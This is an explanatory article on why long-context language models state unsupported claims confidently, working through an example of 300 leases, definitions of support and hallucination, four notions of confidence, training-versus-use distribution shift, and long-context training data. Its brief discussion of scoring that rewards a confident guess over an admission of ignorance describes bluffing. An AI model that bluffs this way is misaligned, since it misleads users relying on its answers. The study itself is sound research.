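# Confident unsupported outputs from long-context language models: causes and measurement

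## Support, confidence and long inputs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, so it can follow a question with an answer. If it is given a contract and a question about it, the answer should come from the contract. Companies now use these models to answer questions about large collections of their own documents, such as leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Some of the answers contain claims that the documents don't support. These claims can sound as confident as correct ones, and they are harder for a reader to notice when the collection is larger.

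Researchers disagree about why long-context models confidently make unsupported claims. Some argue that the inputs people give the models differ statistically from the training inputs. Others attribute the problem to how developers assemble training data, how a model's attention mechanism handles a long text, or test scoring that rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance. Comparing these explanations requires counting unsupported claims, and the people counting them first need to agree on what qualifies as one.

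### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is often a single token, but tokenizers, the programs that split the text, cut unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. Thoresen and Smart (2026) note in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* that a sentence in a less widely used language therefore tends to take more tokens.

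At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The software can either always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same question can yield different answers. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, and a lease in the input affects the answer only by changing the token probabilities.

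The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. This teaches the model a good deal about the world, but Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that it encourages text that is plausible in general and does not directly train the model to stay within a given document. In post-training, developers refine the model with example answers and with rewards for preferred outputs. Jacovi and colleagues report that this can steer a model towards accuracy, sometimes reducing other qualities such as creativity. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would produce some errors even if the text contained none, and that current post-training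 leaves many of them in place.

A model answering a question about a document can draw on both the document and what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's next-token probabilities with and without the document. The larger the difference, the more the document is changing the prediction. In the paper's example, the document is about "Paris 2024", but a model that relies on its training still favours "Tokyo".

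The context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model accepts at once. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. All 35 were tested at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000, because Roig left out models that did not natively support the longer inputs. The study included no closed commercial models, so 200,000 tokens is not the industry's limit. A model may also accept more text than it can use well. Its effective context length is the longest input at which it still meets a stated level of performance, and this is often shorter than the context window. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2026) found marked losses of accuracy beyond 32,000 tokens.

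### What counts as support

Suppose a housing company gives a model 300 short leases, about 600 tokens each, and asks questions about them. Together they total about 180,000 tokens, which just fits in a 200,000-token context window. This example is adapted from RIKER, a test Roig built from synthetic leases, field reports and staff evaluations. In RIKER, a program fills a database with invented facts and then writes the documents from it, so the database holds the correct answer to every question.

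A claim is unsupported when the input neither states nor entails it. The input is everything in the context window, including the instructions and the question as well as the documents. It is easy to judge whether the input states a claim, but harder to judge whether it entails one. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) offers a usable test. One or more source passages P support a sentence s in the answer if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

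The test needs a sentence that makes sense without the conversation around it. "It ends in four months" has to become "Maria Okafor's lease ends four months from today", with the actual date in place of "today", before anyone can compare it with a lease. Rashkin and colleagues judge support separately from truth and leave source quality to a different evaluation. Five answers about the leases show how support and truth can differ.

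| Answer | What the 300 leases contain | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Okafor's rent is $1,450 a month. | Her lease gives that figure. | Yes | Yes |
| Her lease ends on 28 February 2027. | One clause starts the lease on 1 March 2025; another sets a term of 24 months. | Yes | Yes |
| Her building dates from 1931. | Nothing about the building's age. City records give 1931. | No | Yes |
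| Tom Lindqvist's rent is $15,400 a month. | His lease gives $15,400, a typing error for $1,540. | Yes | No |
| Daniel Reyes's rent is $1,450 a month. | No lease names him. | No | Unknown |

No single clause states the end date of Okafor's lease, but two clauses together determine it. Rashkin and colleagues give a similar example, in which a passage with George Harrison's birth date and the release month of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. Entailment is less clear in another of their examples, where a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system states that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know already that those three films make up the trilogy. No definition settles how much background knowledge a reader may use, and trained annotators in Rashkin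 and colleagues' studies reached moderate to high, but not complete, agreement.

People find the building's age the hardest case to accept as an error, and sometimes it is not one. A tenant who asks for general background may be glad of it. However, the prompts in the FACTS Grounding test, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) carried over unchanged into a second version, instruct the model to use only the supplied document, and under that instruction the date should not appear. "Unsupported" describes how a claim relates to the input, not whether it is useful. Support matters because a reader who has only the leases cannot tell a correct 1931 from an invented one. Wrong additions may well be more common than correct ones. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), studied one-sentence summaries of articles and found that over 90%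 of the additions a reader could not infer from the article were also wrong. Their summarisation systems are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate today.

In the example of Lindqvist's rent, the typist made the error and the model accurately reported what the text said. If the model had answered $1,540, the answer would have been true but unsupported, unless another clause indicated that figure. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a similar example in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001. A model that answers 1998 is right about Google but unfaithful to the text.

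Lease documents can also contradict each other. If an amendment raises Okafor's rent to $1,600, the original lease still contains the sentence about $1,450, but the input as a whole no longer supports $1,450 as her current rent. Someone has to decide which document prevails. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, call this decision a conflict policy and recommend that every test state its policy.

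A fabrication, such as Daniel Reyes's rent, is an unsupported answer to a question that the input cannot answer. The fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions to which a model gives a substantive answer. Roig produces some of them by asking about people who appear nowhere in the documents, using names from the unused part of the same pool so that the questions look plausible. Others ask about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The right response to either kind is abstention, which means saying that the input does not contain the answer or that the model does not know.

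Grounding is finding and correctly using information that is present in the input. A model that gives Okafor's rent as $1,540 fails at grounding, as does one that abstains. The $1,540 claim is unsupported, but it is not a fabrication in the sense used here, because the leases contained the answer. Distinguishing grounding from fabrication matters in practice because Roig found that models that excel at finding facts may still invent missing ones.

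### Why "hallucination" will not do

Most of the literature calls these errors "hallucination", but authors disagree on what the word covers. Liu and colleagues report that machine translation researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence, while summarisation researchers used it for content that the source document did not support, whether or not it was true. As models became able to answer from memory, many authors extended the term to any fluent statement that is factually wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count this reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who tests general knowledge might not.

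The leases show how much turns on the choice:

- Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which lets the true date of 1931 through. They mention a common alternative, output without grounding in the training data or the prompt.
- Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, have a category of "faithfulness hallucination" for content that the input does not support even if it is correct. The date falls inside it.
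- Thoresen and Smart also work with faithfulness, and add answers that contradict themselves.
- Liu and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim, true, false and unknown, and count only the false ones. Reyes's rent would come out as unknown unless the test added a rule that whatever the leases omit is false.
- Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, reserve the word for answers that change when someone rephrases the question. A model that gave Reyes the same invented rent every time would not be hallucinating at all.

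The standard subdivisions of hallucination have also shifted. For Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), an intrinsic hallucination distorts information in the document, and an extrinsic one adds information that the document does not contain. Bang, Ji and colleagues, in *HalluLens* (2025), object that earlier surveys confuse hallucination with factual error. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it lacks support in the supplied context, and extrinsic if it lacks support in what the model should have seen during pretraining. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) follow this scheme in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* Reyes's rent is therefore extrinsic under the 2020 definitions and intrinsic under the 2025 ones. Two published "hallucination rates" may measure entirely different things, whereas "unsupported" has a fixed meaning.

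### Four things called confidence

"Confident" is also ambiguous. Agnimo and colleagues observe that some authors use "confidence" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, while others use "confidence" only for how sure a model is of one particular response. "Confidence" is used for at least four different quantities.

**Token probability** is the number from the formula above, or some average of its factors. It measures how expected a string of tokens was, not how likely the claim is to be correct. Length alone can lower it. An answer of twelve tokens, each with probability 0.9, has an overall probability of about 0.28. Variety of wording also lowers it, because probability is split between phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "$1,450 a month" and "a monthly rent of $1,450".

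**A stated percentage** is a figure the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates this figure as text, the same way it generates the answer, but the figure has the advantage of being a claim someone can test. Liu and colleagues point out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and that the weaker one can be checked only with a number attached, such as "70% likely".

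**Agreement between repeated samples** is the share of several runs that give the same answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Low agreement was a useful warning there, but high agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. In one example from a company preprint, Flouro and Chadwick asked a model to name the largest planet. The model had 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they had compressed it further. They varied the phrasing of the question and decoded greedily, and six of its answers named the sun.

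**Unhedged wording** has no qualifiers such as "probably", "it appears" or "I could not find". It is the only one of the four that a reader sees without asking for more. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a student bluffing in an exam by answering "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

A single answer can score high on one of these and low on another. Suppose the 300 leases include one for a Daniel Reyna at $1,450 and none for Daniel Reyes. Asked about Reyes, the model writes, "Daniel Reyes pays $1,450 a month." The following numbers are invented but consistent with one another. The exact sentence has a probability of only 0.08, because many other sentences could give the same figure. Nine samples out of ten give $1,450, because Reyna's lease leads nearly all of them to that figure. Asked for its confidence as a percentage, the model writes 60%. The sentence itself contains no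 hedge. Someone who asks whether the model was confident could therefore get four defensible answers, but the claim about Reyes is unsupported whichever measure they use.

Experiments are needed to show whether any of these quantities can identify unsupported claims. Part of the question is calibration, or how closely stated or computed confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of uncertainty and found that they were often weakly linked to hallucination. The choice of measure also depends on access, because using token probabilities requires access to the model's computations, while measuring agreement requires only the text of several answers and the money to generate them.

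### What a long input adds

All of this applies even to a single page, and longer inputs make it worse, partly because the model has more places to look. Roig's collection of about 32,000 tokens holds 110 documents, and the one of about 200,000 tokens holds 637, including 60 leases. The answer to a question about one tenant's rent is in one of those 637 documents. To count a landlord's leases, the model must find every one of them, and missing one makes the count wrong.

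The number of near-matches also grows. Leases from one company share a template, so 299 other sentences differ from the one stating Okafor's rent only in the name, address and figure. The same landlords and agents recur across files, and Roig builds this into RIKER by having one sales agent appear in a lease, a field report and a staff evaluation. An older and very common test, the "needle in a haystack", hides an arbitrary fact in unrelated text and asks the model to find it. Roig objects that the fact is easy to find because it does not belong there. Okafor's rent does not stand out from the text around it, and a model that picks up a neighbouring figure instead gives an answer with the right form and currency and a believable amount.

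Readers also lose the ability to check the output against the source when the input is long. The source documents in the FACTS Grounding test average 2,500 tokens, according to Jacovi and colleagues. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a document of that length takes under ten minutes to read, while the 300 leases would take about nine hours. Long answers add to the work because each claim must be checked separately.

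Depending on the answer, a check may take only part of those nine hours. If the model gives Okafor's rent and names her lease, the reader opens one file. If it gives a rent for Reyes, the reader has to establish that none of the 300 leases is his. A text search for his name may do that in seconds if the scans are clean and the spelling is right. An answer such as "none of these leases allows subletting" is harder to check, because a clause can permit subletting without using the word. A correct abstention is hard to check in the same way, because the evidence for it is the whole collection rather than any single passage.

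## Input distributions in training and in use

A model may make unsupported claims because the texts users give it differ from its training texts. The training data may include millions of web pages and short conversations, but few or no bundles of 300 near-identical leases. Good results on the training texts would then be weak evidence of how the model handles the leases.

P is the training distribution, meaning the probability distribution of the inputs on which developers trained the model. Q is the deployment distribution, meaning the distribution of the inputs the model receives in use. This P is unrelated to the passages P in Rashkin and colleagues' test. For the housing company, nearly all inputs drawn from Q are lease bundles followed by a question. Using a single P is a simplification, because a model goes through both pretraining and post-training, and an input can be common in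 one and rare in the other.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that this mismatch leads to confident unsupported claims runs as follows:

1. Training minimises average loss under P, so it constrains a model's answers only where P puts weight.
2. Long inputs in use often lie where P puts little weight.
3. The model must still output a probability distribution over next tokens for those inputs.
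4. Nothing forces that distribution to be flat, with probability spread thinly over many tokens.

The claim about training follows from how developers set the weights. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe training as a search for parameters that minimise an objective function, which depends on a sample of input-output pairs. With m pairs and a loss ℓ that measures how badly the model does on one of them, the usual objective is the average

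L = (1/m) × [ℓ(x₁, y₁) + ℓ(x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(x_m, y_m)]

The usual loss for a language model is cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), which is large when the model gave the actual continuation y a low probability. If the sample comes from P, L approaches the average loss under P as m grows. An input that P never produces contributes nothing to L, and one that P produces once in a million draws contributes almost nothing. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, point out that even a perfect minimum of this loss determines a model's predictions only on inputs with positive training probability. They add that a small average loss does not guarantee accuracy on every familiar input.

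The premises imply that a model with a very low training loss can still give a confident unsupported answer about the leases, but not that it is likely to. A model trained on short contracts may handle long bundles well because the patterns it learned carry over, or it may fail on them with low confidence. Even if it fails confidently, the mismatch between training and use may not be the cause, since the model could make the same error on an input that was common in training, for instance because post-training rewarded guessing. Determining whether the mismatch matters requires testing how trained models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

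### How the mix of inputs changes the error rate

The arithmetic of a mismatch is simple. Let e(x) be the probability that the model answers input x wrongly. Its average error under P is the sum of P(x) × e(x) over all inputs, and its average error under Q is the same sum with Q(x) in place of P(x). Multiplying and dividing by P(x) connects the two:

error under Q = Σ Q(x) × e(x) = Σ P(x) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × e(x)

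The error under Q is therefore the error under P with each input weighted by Q/P, how many times as common the input is in use as in training. In the following invented example, the model makes errors on 1% of short inputs and 30% of long ones.

| Inputs | Share of P | Share of Q | Q/P | Error rate | Contribution under P | Contribution under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 99% | 20% | 0.202 | 1% | 0.99 points | 0.2 points |
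| Long | 1% | 80% | 80 | 30% | 0.30 points | 24.0 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 1.29% | 24.2% |

The model and its error rate on each type of input are the same in both columns. The average error is about 19 times higher in one column than in the other only because the mix of inputs differs.

The example also shows why training might leave the error rate on long inputs high. Halving that rate would lower the average under P by 0.15 points, while halving the error rate on short inputs, which is already only 1%, would lower it by about 0.5 points. A developer tracking the average under P would therefore prefer to work on short inputs. Under Q, halving the error rate would lower the average by 12 points for long inputs and 0.1 points for short ones.

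The formula fails if some inputs have positive probability under Q but zero under P. If P contained no long inputs, for example, the sum over P would cover only short ones and return 0.2%, missing the other 24 points. If long inputs are merely rare in P, the formula is correct, but estimates from a sample are imprecise. A sample of 1,000 inputs from P contains about ten long ones, and the model gets about three of those wrong. Each of these errors counts for eight percentage points under Q, so one more or one fewer by chance moves the estimate from 24% to 32% or 16%. Anyone who reweights a test score to predict errors in a particular use faces the same problem.

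Treating "long" as a single type is also risky. If the long inputs in P are mostly novels, a 30% error rate on them may poorly predict the error rate on lease bundles, where hundreds of sentences resemble the one that matters. The identity always holds for individual inputs, but it holds for groups only if the model does equally well on each group's inputs from P and from Q.

The correct answer to an input must also be the same in training and in use. This condition can fail for questions about the world, because facts change while the wording of the question stays the same. It is less of a problem for questions about supplied documents. Whether the leases support a claim depends on the leases and the conventions for reading them, so the same question about the same leases has the same supported answer whenever someone asks it.

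### Inputs with no training probability

For an input with zero probability under P, it isn't clear what the right prediction would be. The conditional probability p(y | x) is the ratio p(x, y) / p(x). If p(x) is zero, p(x, y) is also zero, and 0/0 is undefined. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) note in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* that many different sets of next-token probabilities therefore correspond to the same distribution over complete texts. Two models could assign the same probability to every text that P can produce, and have identical training loss, but complete a zero-probability prompt differently.

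Nobody can list the zero-probability inputs of a commercial model, so Mészáros and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages whose rules determine which inputs have zero probability. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, with all the a's first, as in "aaabbb". No training string begins with the prompt "bbaab", because it breaks the rule about order and no continuation can fix that. Adding one more "a" would still make the numbers equal. The researchers tested several architectures, including the Transformer, on which most large language models are based, and measured how often the completed string had equal numbers of a's and b's.

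| Architecture | Test loss | Equal numbers, ordinary prompts | Equal numbers, zero-probability prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 100% | 66% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 44% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 38% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 100% | 30% |
| Choosing tokens at random | – | 11% | 15% |

These figures are averages of the best accuracy from each of five training runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the models did. The runs also varied a good deal. All four architectures were perfect on the ordinary prompts, and the one with the slightly higher test loss did best on the impossible ones. The training data clearly did not determine how the models would respond to the impossible prompts, but their responses were not random, because they carried over part of what they had learned.

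The researchers suggest that the models favour simple rules. During training, their Transformer first learned to put a's before b's and only later learned to match the numbers. Such a preference could help or hurt when a model answers questions about documents. Answering every question about a tenant's rent with a figure is a simpler rule than doing so only when the tenant has a lease, and a model that carried over the simpler rule would invent a rent for Daniel Reyes. This is a conjecture that the experiment with a's and b's doesn't test. The experiment does show that a model's behaviour isn't necessarily arbitrary where the training data leaves it unconstrained.

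The result for the Transformer did not hold for every language. In a language of b's followed by an even number of a's, the Transformer followed the even-number rule on only 7% of the zero-probability prompts, compared with 50% for random choice. It also did badly on ordinary prompts in that language, so it had failed to learn the language, rather than learning it and failing to extend it.

### Why novelty alone cannot explain failure

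Taken literally, the claim that long inputs have low probability under P is almost always true, so it is a poor explanation of errors. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^900,000 possible sequences of 180,000 tokens, and no training set could contain more than a vanishing fraction of them. The bundle of 300 leases is new to the model, but so are last week's sales report and nearly every paragraph anyone types. If novelty alone caused errors, models would fail on nearly everything, yet some were very good at finding facts in Roig's synthetic documents, whose contents were invented.

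Much of what a model learns applies to inputs it has never seen. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, gives the example of integer addition, where no training set could include every sum. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523. A model cannot work out an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training data, but it can learn the rule behind a systematic one. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on systematic facts. Reading a rent out of a lease looks systematic in this sense. The rule is the same for any name and figure, so it shouldn't matter that Okafor's lease was not in the training data.

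Tong and colleagues found that small models could do a new calculation only when they followed a plan made up entirely of familiar steps. They trained the models on three operations with the numbers 0 to 16, where results wrap round past 16: add 1, double, and subtract 3. They then asked for 2x − 1, which results from doing the three in that order but which the models had never learned as a single operation. Given 64 examples and asked for the answer directly, the models were wrong 96.5% of the time, no better than guessing among 17 numbers. When they followed a plan made up of the three familiar operations, the error fell to 0.8%. With a plan of the same length that reached the same result through two unfamiliar operations, it was about 90%. The models were tiny and received the plan ready-made, so the error rates don't carry over to commercial systems, but the distinction between a new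 task and new steps does.

The premise is therefore more useful when it is about kinds of input. Long inputs in use may require things that training inputs rarely required, such as telling apart 300 clauses that differ in one name, or using a sentence from 150,000 tokens earlier. Whether they do depends on the training data, including how long its documents are and where in them the relevant information tends to appear.

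Longer prompts can either increase or reduce hallucination. In an appendix on prompts, Kalai and Vempala observe that very long prompts can make hallucination unnecessary. In their extreme case, the prompts are complete documents, distributed exactly as the model would have written them, so a model that adds nothing never hallucinates. More generally, a model has less to invent when the facts are in the prompt rather than the completion, as with a question about Okafor's rent.

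According to the same appendix, out-of-distribution prompts can greatly increase hallucination. Every model has some worst prompt, and its hallucination rate would be terrible if users sent nothing else. The appendix gives the example of a prompt that begins to name the 15 Elves of San Salami, who don't exist. A question about Daniel Reyes's rent has the same flaw, because it presupposes a lease that isn't in the input. This flaw doesn't require a long input, since a user could ask the same question after giving the model a single lease. The observation about the worst prompt also doesn't show how often users send prompts like it.

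### Measured shifts in user prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured the gap between P and Q on real prompts. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models, mostly in 2023 and early 2024. They kept the English opening messages and divided them by date, by location, and by type of user (how early people started using the service and how often they wrote).

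Each comparison used two copies of the same base model, fine-tuned on equal numbers of prompts and responses. One copy was trained on data from one group, say prompts from Tokyo. The other, called the oracle, was trained on data from the group that supplied the test prompts, say California, but not on the test prompts themselves. GPT-4o then chose the better of the two models' answers to each of 100 test prompts. The study made 192 such comparisons for each of three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

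Of the several statistics used to measure the shift, MAUVE was the most sensitive. It converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their content, groups similar ones, and compares how often each group occurs in the two collections. A score near 1 means the collections are alike, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap.

| How the prompts differ | Average MAUVE | Shifted model lost to oracle | Shifted model beat oracle |
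|---|---|---|---|
| Random split (baseline) | 0.96 | – | – |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Prompt distributions clearly shift, and models trained on a different group of prompts from the one they were tested on usually produced answers that the judge ranked lower. In the comparisons over time, both the shift and the loss rate grew with the time gap between the training and test prompts. But across the three kinds of comparison, the size of the shift predicted the harm poorly. User groups differed least by MAUVE, yet the shifted models lost 87% of those comparisons, about twice the rate in the comparisons over time.

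The design may explain part of this. In the comparisons over time, both models trained on data from some of the same months, which would make them more alike. For user groups, Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often resend the same template with small changes. An oracle trained on those users' prompts may have seen near-copies of the test prompts. If so, the 87% partly reflects how much near-copies help, and a general similarity measure such as MAUVE could easily miss that effect.

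The study also shows why it matters which training stage P refers to. Here, P covers only the fine-tuning prompts. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was much closer to its baseline than MAUVE was. The researchers suspect that pretraining had already made most of the prompts predictable. If so, the judged quality of the answers fell even though the prompts were ordinary by pretraining standards.

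LENS offers only indirect evidence about unsupported claims. An answer can lose a comparison because it is shorter or less well formatted, so the 88% loss rate doesn't measure how often answers were wrong. The test prompts were chat messages, with no large document collections to check claims against. The results make it more plausible that a mismatch between P and Q makes a model's answers worse, but they don't show that it causes the model to make unsupported claims.

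### What a model outputs on unfamiliar input

A language model outputs a probability distribution for any input, because the last step of its computation turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model doesn't have to answer the question, since it can give a high probability to the tokens that begin a reply such as "None of these leases names". Kalai and Vempala note that a completion such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely if the training data contain no such retractions. Post-training could make abstentions more probable, but it may not if the scoring rewards guesses.

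Nothing forces the next-token distribution to be flat, but a user wouldn't want it to be, because a model with a perfectly flat distribution would produce gibberish. A well-behaved model with no information about Reyes would give a high probability to an abstention, or at least spread its probability over many possible rents. In either case, its next-token distribution could be sharply peaked for most of the sentence. The important quantity is the probability the model gives to one particular wrong answer.

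Tong and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on confidence with odd inputs. They gave two Qwen3 models worked examples of three-digit addition, followed by a problem with the answer 1345. In one condition, the examples used a plus sign. In another, they all used a multiplication sign but still gave sums, as in "120 × 345 = 465". In a third, each example used a multiplication, division or minus sign chosen at random, again with a sum as the result. The researchers varied the number of examples from 1 to 50 and recorded the probability that each model gave to each digit of 1345.

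This probability was high and steady with plus signs. The probability was unstable at first when the sign was wrong but consistent, and it recovered as examples accumulated. It stayed low and erratic when the signs kept changing, even with many examples. The 30-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern as the 235-billion-parameter model, but with larger swings.

Their theory accounts for the difference. Each example supplies some evidence, α, about which task the user has in mind, while an odd instruction pushes the model towards the wrong task by some amount C. After N examples the error is at most roughly

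β × exp(−αN + C)

where β is a constant. If the same odd instruction appears throughout, C stays fixed, and enough examples will outweigh it. If every example has a different odd instruction, C grows along with N, and further examples may not help. The bound applies to an idealised predictor, and the error of a real model includes a further term for how far it departs from that ideal.

Sums with a multiplication sign are surely much rarer in training data than sums with a plus sign, so the recovery is evidence that unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to failure. Tong and colleagues don't claim that such prompts had zero probability in training, a claim nobody outside the developer could check. However, the experiment is an inconclusive test of the premise about flatness, because "confidence" here means only the probability of the correct digits. When it is low, the model may be spreading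 its probability over many digits or may be nearly certain of a wrong one, such as the first digit of a product, and users would experience these failures very differently.

### Hallucination as inevitable and as negligible

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove two mathematical results that seem to settle how much a mismatch between training inputs and inputs in use matters, but the results appear to contradict each other. Both are proved in the same framework, where a language model is any computer program that turns an input string into an output string, and each input has a set of acceptable outputs. The model hallucinates on an input if its output is not in that set. This definition covers more than unsupported claims, since an empty answer can also count as a hallucination.

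The inevitability theorem, a slightly stronger version of one that Ziwei Xu and colleagues published in 2024, states that for some choice of acceptable outputs, every possible model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. The proof is a diagonal argument. All computer programs can be listed as h₁, h₂, h₃, ..., and all inputs as s₁, s₂, s₃, .... The acceptable outputs for s₁ exclude whatever h₁ outputs on it, those for s₂ exclude the outputs of h₁ and h₂, and those for s₁₀₀ exclude the outputs of the first hundred programs. Some strings always remain acceptable, because only finitely many are excluded for each input. The program h₃ is therefore wrong on s₃ and every later input, and every other program is likewise wrong from its own place in the list onwards.

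The negligibility theorem concerns how often a model receives inputs on which it fails. Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training procedure can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, given enough training data in which every example has an acceptable output. This holds whatever the acceptable outputs are, including the adversarial ones described above.

The theorems are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, if we draw positive whole numbers so that 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, 3 has probability 1/8, and so on, numbers greater than 20 come up less than once in a million draws on average, even though there are infinitely many of them. A model can likewise fail on infinitely many inputs that almost never occur. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations people see in practice are caused by data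 or algorithms and are not explained by the diagonal argument. That conclusion seems right, because people don't write documents such as leases to defeat every program on a list.

The negligibility theorem is no more reassuring for long inputs, because it assumes that the inputs in training and in use come from the same distribution. The proof relies heavily on this assumption. Its training procedure memorises the examples and returns an empty string for any input it hasn't seen. This works because very long inputs are rare, so errors beyond some length hardly affect the average, and with enough data the program will have memorised nearly every shorter input that is likely to come up. The amount of data required grows exponentially with that length, and already exceeds 10^30 examples for an alphabet of 27 characters and inputs of up to 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues use the procedure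 to prove the theorem and don't propose it as a way to build a model.

Suppose the program has memorised the answers to all short inputs, and 1% of the inputs in the training distribution P are too long for it. Its error under P is about 1%. If 80% of the inputs in Q, the distribution in use, are too long, its error under Q is about 80%. The guarantee under P is still correct, but it allows the program to fail on long inputs because they are rare in P.

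Bowen Xu makes a general version of this objection. He accepts that hallucination can become rare in a "closed world", where the training and test distributions match, but argues that real systems face an "open world", where past regularities may not hold. In his view, errors from false generalisation are then inevitable, and answering "I don't know" to everything unfamiliar would avoid them only by giving up generalisation. He also rejects the older inevitability theorem, partly because real inputs have a maximum length, so a large enough training set could in principle cover them all. In practice, 10^900,000 possible inputs are too many for any training set to cover.

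His argument shows that no finite training set can guarantee correct answers in an open world, but not that errors must be frequent. It also applies less well to supplied documents than to questions about the world. If no lease names Daniel Reyes, a model that replies "His name is not in the leases" has answered correctly and generalised successfully.

Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that models must make unsupported claims about a source they have been given. Their theorem about inevitable hallucination covers arbitrary facts that a model produces without a prompt. A system that can check its outputs against the source can discard those that fail. Bowen Xu replies to such proposals that a trained checker also has to generalise, and will make its own mistakes on unfamiliar cases. For the leases, the text determines whether a claim has support, but a model that checks the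 claim against all 180,000 tokens faces the same unfamiliar input as the model that wrote it.

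## How long-context training data differ from real inputs

Differences between training data and real inputs may cause unsupported claims. Training data can differ from the housing company's lease bundles in how often a model must use distant text, whether claims and evidence are kept together, and what kinds of answers the data demonstrate. Researchers have measured several of these differences, and in some cases they reduced one and checked whether the model improved.

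### Long sequences made of short documents

Training on long texts is expensive, so developers usually pretrain a model on short sequences and then train it further on longer ones (Fang, Wang and colleagues, *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, 2024). According to *Libra* (2026), a paper on the efficiency of long-context training, most samples in long-context datasets are short, while the longest approach one million tokens. Developers pack many short documents into each sequence to avoid wasting space, so a long training sequence may not contain a long document. They may also mask attention between the documents so that the model processes each one separately.

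In *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens of the same document came before each token that the model had to predict. In a stream of 16,000-token (16K) sequences, 72.6% of the training signal came from tokens with less than 4K of their own document before them. The figure would have been 25% if every sequence had held a single 16K document. When the housing company's model answers a question, every token of the answer has about 180,000 tokens before it.

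Zhu and colleagues then changed the balance without changing the texts. Their method, EXACT, raises the loss weight of tokens with long context by 15% on average, and by more for the rarest context lengths. In the 16K stream, this increased the share of the signal supplied by tokens with at least 4K of context only slightly, from 27.4% to 30.3%. They compared EXACT with standard training in seven Qwen and Llama models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using two tests. RULER has synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks. NoLiMa's questions share few words with the relevant sentence, so matching words is not enough.

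Scores rose in all 28 comparisons, by between 0.8 and 17.9 points. The largest gain, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on RULER, is hard to explain with such a small reweighting. The 1-billion and 8-billion models gained only about 2 points on the same benchmark at the lengths used in training. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the reweighting raises scores than of how much it raises them.

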